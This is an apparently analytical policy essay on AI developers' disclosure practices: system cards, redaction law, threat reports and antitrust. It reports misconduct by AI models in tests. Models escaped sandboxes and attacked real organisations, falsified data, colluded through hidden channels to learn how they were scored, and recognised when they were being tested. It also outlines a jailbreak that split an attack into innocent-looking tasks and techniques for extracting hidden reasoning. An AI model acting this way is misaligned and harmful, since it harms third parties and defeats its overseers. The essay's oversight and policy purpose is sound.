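Developers run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic acknowledged for Fable 5.1. Outsiders check some of the results, usually with little time. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 over 10 working days and gave it five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary of the tests before METR approved the final text.

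The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a test for Astra based on real cases in which AI systems had attacked open-source software projects. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to a project under a false identity. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute did not know how much Astra's behaviour depended on recognising that it was in a simulation.

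Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was short and Astra often showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI included this conclusion in its system card.

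### Safeguards, training and redactions

The cards describe safeguards in outline. OpenAI wrote that it encrypts Astra's files, monitors all internal use in which the model operates tools, and alerts staff who can stop the work. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. It temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while it worked on reducing false alarms, and said it had found no critical-severity jailbreak.

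A competitor could copy the general design from this but would not learn how a classifier produces its results, which signals lead OpenAI to flag a user, or exactly how wide a safety margin is. Attackers would also want these details, so some of the secrecy protects the public.

Both companies write less about training. In the Astra card's section on data and training, OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them to reduce personal information. In the equivalent section for Fable 5.1, Anthropic mentions public and private datasets, pages collected by its web crawler, and synthetic data that other models generated. In these sections, neither company names any dataset or says how much computing power it used.

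Anthropic has also redacted parts of its separate risk reports. In its 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the company said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it. Some outside reviewers would see the full version. In another risk report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, leaving only the words "Appendix redacted" in the table of contents.

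Anthropic is therefore telling readers that the information it leaves unpublished is of two different kinds. Rivals usually can't tell which kind was redacted in a particular place, and neither can an antitrust enforcer without asking.

System cards normally accompany a release, so outsiders learn less about models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, partly fills this gap. It has a section on how the company covers unreleased models, and it discusses Mythos 5 alongside a model it calls only "Model 2". Competitors can learn that this model exists and how Anthropic assesses its risks, but not which product it might become. If a developer publishes only system cards and decides not to release a model because it is too dangerous, rivals may never learn about it, even though it is the model they most need to know about.

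### How late the information arrives

A card usually comes out on the day of the release, by which time the developer has been training and testing the model for months. The developers' own dates give a minimum for the delay:

| Document | Earlier event | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 | Finished 26 October 2025 | 67 days |
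| Card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Two to three months |
| Card for GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| Card for Opus 5.5 | METR began 10 working days of testing by about 8 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | At least two weeks |

The first row understates the wait, because Anthropic (2025) was reporting on a model that it had released that May.

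The Astra dates are more encouraging. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. So a developer can warn everyone within a day if it chooses to. But the announcement gave rivals the conclusion without the evidence. In a later update before the release, OpenAI was still promising more details of its testing in the system card at launch. In early August, a competitor that wanted to run the same tests on its own next model would have had to ask OpenAI privately how it had tested Astra or wait almost four weeks.

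Slower releases could lengthen the delay between a developer learning something about its model and the public being able to read it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models* reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of research product management, said the company had responded to calls for a slower pace with longer testing periods and new kinds of evaluation. The extra testing probably makes the eventual system card better, but it also means a longer delay before anyone outside Anthropic can read the findings.

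### How uneven the record is

Other developers have published less than Anthropic, or published later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

System cards varied in length as much as in timing. When Google and Anthropic both released new models in November 2025, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro with the 150 pages from Anthropic. He complained that both companies described tests from which they said they had learned a lot, then withheld the results. In *GPT 5.5*, published in 2026, he still found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" next to Anthropic's. This is one reader's opinion, and a long card isn't necessarily informative,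 but differences this large affect what a rival can find out.

In the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score developers out of 100 on what they disclose, the average fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, and the five members of the Frontier Model Forum included in the index scored in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. The researchers had changed some of the questions since 2024, so a harder test may explain part of the fall. The index also covers much more than safety, so a company could score well and still disclose little about dangerous capabilities.

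By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both publishing detailed system cards on release day, and some disclosure had become a legal duty. How much developers publish still varies. Two companies that both publish long cards may have little left to tell each other about test results. But if a developer publishes only a few pages, almost everything it tells them about its results could be new.

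### Can anyone compare the results?

The cards are quite good for comparing a company's new model with its old one. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 tasks, so their counts of serious violations, which fell from 73 to 34, are directly comparable. Anthropic's sandbox figures compare successive versions of Mythos in the same way.

Comparing two cards from the same company is risky. OpenAI warns readers not to treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly, and it replaced some of its alignment tests with newer versions the same day. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 three times in under two weeks.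 The one score whose correction is easy to check moved by a tenth of a point, so these changes may not matter much, but a reader using a saved copy could quote a score the developer has withdrawn.

Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from their publications or public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. Even scores on the same benchmark can mislead. Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym in the main cyber results but 1.3 percent in the decoy test, because OpenAI had picked the hardest problems for the decoy test. Safeguards also make scores harder to compare, since testing the bare model measures something different from testing the product customers use.

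Astra never attacked OpenAI's decoy, while Mythos 5.2 went outside Anthropic's sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. Nobody could tell from these figures which model is less likely to break out of a test, because the tests differed. Anthropic designed most of its scenarios so that escaping was the only way to succeed, and in the UK institute's test, which had different rules, Astra attacked outside targets in 12 percent of runs.

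The results for Astra and Mythos 5.2 would be much easier to compare if one institute ran the same test on both, and the UK institute has tested both models. The developers still decide how much access testers get. Apollo could compare how often Astra and GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested, but it couldn't compare Astra with Sol, the model Astra replaced, because it didn't have access to Sol's chain of thought.

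## What must be published by law, and what may be redacted?

System cards were voluntary at first, so a developer could publish one late or not at all. Governments have since passed laws that make part of the practice compulsory. Under each law, developers publish some safety information on a website, send some confidentially to a regulator, and keep the rest private.

### California

The main American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model could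 do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No later than the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how outsiders were involved. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement. For a model above the computing threshold, a delay like Google's in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card would now break the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

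The law requires only summaries and encourages developers to disclose more, so most of the detail in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards is still voluntary. A developer could cut its next card from 200 pages to ten and probably still comply. A private conversation that reveals little beyond the public record today would then reveal a lot, even if the people in it said the same things.

A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB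 53 exempts these filings from public records requests, so rivals can't get them that way.

From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised and aggregated information about incidents once a year. This may not hide much, because there are so few frontier developers. If the report gives a total of two incidents, a developer that had one of them may be able to guess who had the other.

The developer can keep everything else private, including the full results behind its summaries and any incident outside the law's narrow definition. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would count only if it met another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises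 catastrophic risk. So developers may have no duty to tell anyone in California about some of the near misses that other developers would most like to know about.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. Both laws require published frameworks and confidential incident reports, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Auditors can read unpublished material, so an audit gives the public some assurance about it without disclosing it to rivals.

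The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. Providers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the office their safety framework and a report on each model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. They publish summarised versions only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

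The European regulator therefore receives much more than California's does, but the European public has a weaker guarantee of seeing anything. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

### The federal bill

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. The leading proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would keep California's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports. It would also shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and drop the condition that someone must have been hurt, so an escaped model or stolen weights would be reportable.

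Large developers would have to commission an independent audit every year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor would see the unredacted material, but the developer could forbid copying or note-taking. The largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation, which would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the audits and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

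One provision would create a new gap in the public record. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could delay publishing its transparency report until a wider release, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department. Until then, the government would have the report but rival developers wouldn't, even though some outside organisations would already be using a powerful model.

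The July version of the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in these areas, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

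Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also require developers to make disclosures and undergo audits about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people. Safety information is hard to separate from business information here, because how much a developer's models speed up its own research can indicate both the danger and how soon its next product might arrive. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

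### The grounds for redaction

| Text | Commercial grounds | Safety and security grounds | Who receives the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "trade secrets" | The developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Nobody automatically; the developer keeps it for five years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | "trade secret" | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The Commerce Department |
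| EU Code of Practice | "sensitive commercial information" | Anything that would make safety or security measures less effective | The EU's AI Office |

Both American texts also allow redactions that are needed to comply with other laws.

California requires redactions to be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, and the developer must describe "the character and justification" of each, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state doesn't automatically receive the redacted text, so an official who doubts a justification has to ask for it. The federal bill would give the Commerce Department the unredacted document, but it would loosen the test for redactions by omitting the word "necessary". It is also inconsistent about audit reports. One clause has the developer send the department a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything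 published with redactions.

The new ground for redaction, "risk-prevention mechanisms", would probably cover how a classifier decides which requests to block. Under SB 53, a developer withholding this information would have to argue that it was a trade secret or that publishing it would endanger the public, and it usually could. The new ground may therefore do more to make redactions easier to justify than to change what developers redact.

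Anthropic redacted parts of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, citing misuse and commercial grounds. The misuse ground is close to California's public safety ground. The commercial ground is wider than "trade secrets" and sounds more like the European wording. Anthropic also weighs its own interest against the public's, which SB 53 doesn't require.

California's redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53. A separate risk report may not be covered, since a system card can satisfy the duty to report on a new model. In a covered document, the words "Appendix redacted" alone, as in another of Anthropic's risk reports, would not be enough unless the company explained the redaction elsewhere.

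### What a redaction says about competition

In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that redacts a passage as a trade secret is therefore claiming that the passage has commercial value, while one that redacts for security is claiming that some people could use it to do harm. Neither claim determines whether the passage is competitively sensitive, which depends on what rivals could learn from it about the company's plans.

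A developer's program that sorts through millions of test transcripts and picks out the alarming ones could save a rival months of work, so it may well be a trade secret. But the rival would learn nothing from it about the developer's prices or next launch. A price just quoted to a customer is the opposite case. The customer is usually free to repeat it, so it is hard to call it a trade secret, yet the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers in 1969 for telling one another such prices.

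Material redacted for security also overlaps only partly with competitively sensitive information. Instructions for getting a model to explain nerve agents are dangerous to publish but have no bearing on price, whereas a warning about an unreleased model's hacking ability is both dangerous and competitively sensitive.

The grounds for redaction are still useful to a lawyer deciding what developers can share privately. It makes sense to hide a jailbreak from the public but explain it to another developer, who can use the explanation to protect its own model. It is harder to see why a company would redact something as a trade secret and then give it to its closest competitor. There may be a good reason, such as a confidentiality agreement that limits how the competitor uses it, but an enforcer would want to know what the company got in return. I expect most of the legally safe material to be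 in the security redactions, with accounts of unreleased models as the main exception.

### Why compulsory publication is easier to defend

A company that publishes something because the law requires it has not, by doing so, made an agreement with its rivals. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent ceiling amounted to price-fixing. The Supreme Court rejected this because the city had imposed the ceiling and the landlords had only obeyed it. EU law reaches a similar result where national law leaves companies no room to act independently.

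Confidential reports to a regulator are also low-risk, since they don't go to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which usually runs one way from companies to an authority, from information sharing, in which all participants contribute and learn. The distinction is sound, although the forum represents the developers and so has an interest in keeping voluntary sharing separate from its members' legal duties.

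Rivals that agree on what to publish have to defend the agreement under antitrust law, but they could often do so because customers benefit from being able to compare products. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which seems unlikely to have harmed customers. The danger is that rivals could also agree on what to leave out. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding that dentists had broken the law by jointly refusing to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists had argued that insurers might make bad decisions about care if they relied on X-rays alone. A joint decision by AI developers to leave certain test results out of their system cards would look uncomfortably similar, even if they thought readers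 would misunderstand the results.

Uniform rules help here because a legislature has chosen what developers must publish. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the law turns developers' voluntary commitments into requirements in order to "establish a level playing field". A developer that was already publishing no longer has to worry that a rival will save money by publishing nothing, and it doesn't need the rival to promise otherwise.

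SB 53 leaves gaps that companies could fill together. It doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and it requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which they can hardly develop without talking to one another. If they also agreed to redact the same categories of results, the statute probably wouldn't protect them from antitrust liability. In *Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a California scheme requiring wine merchants to follow prices set by producers violated antitrust law, because the state enforced the prices without setting or reviewing them.

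A legal duty to publish doesn't remove the economic risk either, as Denmark found when it published concrete prices. But California's transparency reports don't have to include prices, and most of what they cover is already settled by the time they appear. The reports must state the model's release date, but they aren't due until the release.

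## What do threat reports disclose, and what do they leave out?

The transparency laws in California, New York and the EU don't require developers to publish reports on how criminals and spies have used their models. These threat reports are still voluntary, so each company decides when to publish, which cases to describe and how much detail to give. Rivals may have more to gain from threat reports than from system cards, because someone whose account Anthropic closes can open one with OpenAI.

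### The main series

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By its October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted and described more than 40 networks. Its reports used to appear every few months, each with several cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, describes seven, including a romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. Lately OpenAI has also published shorter reports on one or two operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) came out in August, and in October the company described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used fake journalists, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

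Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next full edition ten months later, on 10 September 2026. That edition, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, propaganda, weapons software, fraud and biological research.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has published its AI threat reports about once a quarter since November 2025. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the May 2026 edition, draws on misuse of Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies recover from security breaches. Mandiant's work lets Google see some attacks from the victim's side, even when the attacker used another company's model.

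Microsoft is in a similar position, since it sells access to OpenAI's models and runs a very large security business. It publishes an annual *Digital Defense Report* and describes individual cases on its security blog. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported on five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models.

These series report selected cases. Anthropic wrote that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers can therefore learn what kinds of misuse are possible but not how often they happen. Anthropic has partly filled this gap with a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out by how well they coordinate AI tools, and no longer by their skill.

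The cases in threat reports also depend on what a company happens to notice or hear about. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a scam operation in Cambodia. OpenAI could read the scammers' claims about how much individual victims had lost, but it couldn't check them.

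### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 report, about a group it calls GTG-1002, probably drew more attention than any earlier threat report from an AI developer. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent while closing accounts and notifying victims. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

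Anthropic explained the method in some detail. Human operators chose the targets and connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. They told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm testing a client's defences, and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to attacking it. Claude also sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

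However, Anthropic published no internet addresses, domain names, fingerprints of malicious files or other indicators that a network administrator could search for, and it didn't name the victims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the complete lack of indicators, and other specialists doubted that Claude had done as much as Anthropic claimed. Without indicators, outsiders couldn't confirm that the group was Chinese or connect it with attacks they had seen. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement the day after publishing it. The original version claimed thousands of requests per second, but there had been thousands in total, often several per second.

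The critics had a stronger case about checking Anthropic's claims than about stopping the attackers. Anthropic had reported that the group relied mostly on widely available tools, which many security products already recognise, and the addresses the group had used in September might have been useless to defenders by mid-November. Another AI developer looking for the same group among its own customers would have needed to know how the accounts were registered and paid for, and what the operators' prompts looked like. The report didn't contain that either, apart from the general story about security testing.

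The general account was still useful to other developers, who could test whether the same trick worked on their own models and watch for users who split an attack into innocent-looking pieces. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can now download free software that does much of the same job.

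### More detail in 2026

The September 2026 report gives defenders more usable detail. In one case, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that attacked Ukrainian and European government bodies and stole designs from drone manufacturers. It named seven pieces of the group's malware and said the evidence was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking operation. It also described how the group hijacked hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had published a report on that technique in July, so defenders could combine Microsoft's account of the attack with Anthropic's account of how the group built and ran its tools.

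The report gives its most complete set of indicators for a fraud run by a Chinese app studio. The studio operated more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles exchanged messages with at least 25,000 paying users. Anthropic published the operation's domain names, the address of a server that its traffic passed through, and the names of two app packages and ten of the brands. A company could add the domains to a blocklist the same day.

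But Anthropic didn't publish everything it had. It listed only equipment that it believed the studio controlled, and it gave Apple and Google the details of how the apps had evaded their app store reviews. The studio had also used other companies' models to suggest replies for the real people it employed and to edit pictures. Anthropic told those companies directly and did not name them in the report.

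Anthropic withheld much more from its biological cases, leaving out the institutions, the countries and some of the organisms and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. In one case it did name the virus, chikungunya, because the scientists were trying to find out which mutations would make the virus spread better or evade immunity.

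OpenAI's reports on propaganda, by contrast, contain many details that journalists and social media companies can look up. In its August report, OpenAI named a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, which a group of very probably Russian accounts had been promoting. It found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. It also named Telegram channels that the same users had helped to run. But it disclosed little about the ChatGPT accounts themselves, except that the users wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs.

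### Distillation by Chinese companies

Developers have also used threat reports to accuse rivals of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American developers object when foreign companies do this to their models without permission. OpenAI has complained about it since early 2025, when it said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek was involved. Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign to copy its reasoning. Google called this theft of intellectual property through legitimate access routes, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

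Anthropic has published the most specific claims. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report accuses seven companies. It gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Accounts, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
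| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it built up in two weeks, so its daily rate was probably more than three times as high. The accounts are also hard to assign to one company, because some accounts in Alibaba's network were passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

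The report describes in detail how the copying worked. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before it answered, then saved the reasoning and used it to train its Qwen models. Claude normally hides its raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it, which Anthropic's systems can look up later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic also accused them of secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off Claude's answers as their own models' work.

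Another developer could check whether its own product has the same weakness. It would find it harder to identify the culprits, because Anthropic published the number of accounts but not a list. Anthropic described only a small sample of the techniques it had seen, though it has shared some findings about distillation privately with other developers.

Outsiders can't verify the counts either, because only Anthropic and the accused could have counted the exchanges. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying Chinese competitors as copying its work, and it has cited distillation as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Its figures could still be right, and it gave enough technical detail to make the general claim credible. It is less clear how much the copying helped, because an exchange can be one short answer or hours of programming, and 151 million of them could contain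 very different amounts of useful training data.

### What a rival's security team would still need

Suppose someone on OpenAI's security team read the September report on the day it came out and wanted to find the same people among OpenAI's own users. They would still be missing several things:

- **Indicators for most of the cases.** The dating app list is useful, but the distillation cases come without a comparable list of network addresses or account names.
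- **Account patterns.** Anthropic wrote that Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections, throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards. Many honest customers use some of these too. To pick out the fraudulent accounts, a security team would want to know which email providers, card issuers and sign-up times went together. Some of this information comes from customer records, which raises legal questions of its own.
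- **Detection rules.** Anthropic disclosed that it looks for irregular activity in account data and has built classifiers to detect distillation. It didn't publish what the classifiers look for or how much suspicious activity triggers a ban.
- **The information in time to act on it.** The dating apps were operating in April, and the public learned about them in September.

Detection rules are the hardest of these to publish safely, because methodical attackers would use them to work out what to change. The Russian espionage group had AI agents that checked whether security products could recognise its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it passed. One company trying to extract Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign around the techniques that worked.

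Security companies publish some detection rules, usually ones that are harder to evade or that protect enough people to be worth the risk. In November 2025, Microsoft described SesameOp, malware that received its commands through an OpenAI API so that its traffic would look ordinary. The report included file fingerprints and searches that customers could run on their own networks. OpenAI had already disabled the account. Those rules help companies whose computers the malware might infect. AI developers mostly want to know which of their customers are dangerous, and rules for that depend heavily on how each developer's accounts and products work.

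Anthropic reported that Zhipu had tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, found its safeguards too strong, and switched to an older Claude model and to the best model of "another leading US frontier lab". Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought their safeguards were weaker. The other lab would want to know that its own model was involved, but the report doesn't name it, so readers can only guess which company it was.

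Timing matters most when the attacker returns quickly. In the chikungunya case, a platform was giving virologists covert access to American models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Within weeks, it had changed its software to send more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. The developers of those models needed to know in May or June. Anthropic told the affected companies directly when it finished its investigation, but a company that relied on the public report would have learned about the platform in September.

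Delays of this kind are normal. Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 two months after discovering the group. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician, and OpenAI described the request in February 2026. Investigators need time to establish who is responsible, and publishing early could warn a suspect they are still watching. The extra time makes the public report more reliable but less useful for catching anyone.

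### What publication could do in July 2026

The events of July 2026 are a rare example of what public disclosure can do quickly, in this case when the threat came from the developers' own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, and on 30 July it disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), those break-ins happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

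Anthropic halted its tests three days after OpenAI traced a break-in to a similar test, so it probably went looking because of what had happened at OpenAI. The dates can't prove this, however, or show whether Anthropic learned of OpenAI's finding from a public or private source.

Hugging Face's disclosure alone would have been of limited use to another developer. It came four days before OpenAI identified the source, so it couldn't have warned anyone that a test was to blame. What mattered to Anthropic was that a model had got out of a test and attacked a real company. That fact takes one sentence to state, doesn't help competitors predict prices or launch dates, and is enough to justify pausing similar tests until someone has checked them.

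Repairing the tests takes more information, which OpenAI and METR did not publish until their detailed reports of 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. A developer that read this would know to look for hidden channels between its agents and to check whether they could reach anything connected to the scoring, but in late July it would have had to ask OpenAI for these details.

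If Anthropic knew about any of its three incidents before July, an early warning might have led OpenAI to check its own test before 11 July. If Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its tests after the Hugging Face attack, it could not have given that warning, publicly or privately.

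## What do private exchanges add to the public record?

A developer could have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack through private channels before the detailed reports came out. The main one belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Developers also contact one another directly, as Anthropic did when it found that a dating-app fraud had used other companies' models.

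### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 every member of the forum signed an agreement on sharing safety information. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it leaves out xAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
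- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members may share the names of suspected attackers, their methods and threat indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The forum calls the agreement voluntary, and nothing it has published obliges a member to report what it finds.

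System cards also deal mainly with capabilities of concern, but the agreement covers a narrower range of threats than threat reports do. A person who uses Claude to run fake dating profiles is attacking the customers, and a propagandist who asks ChatGPT for articles isn't attacking a model. Much of what threat reports describe may therefore fall outside the agreement, particularly because the forum limits it to serious risks to national security and public safety.

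In its May 2026 paper on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum also listed nine ways a company may use the information it receives. They include detecting attackers, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. A company may use the information to generate training data, but only to close a known safety gap. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether companies obey these limits. If Google learned about a jailbreak from Anthropic and trained Gemini to resist it, nobody else could easily see whether the same data had improved the product in other ways.

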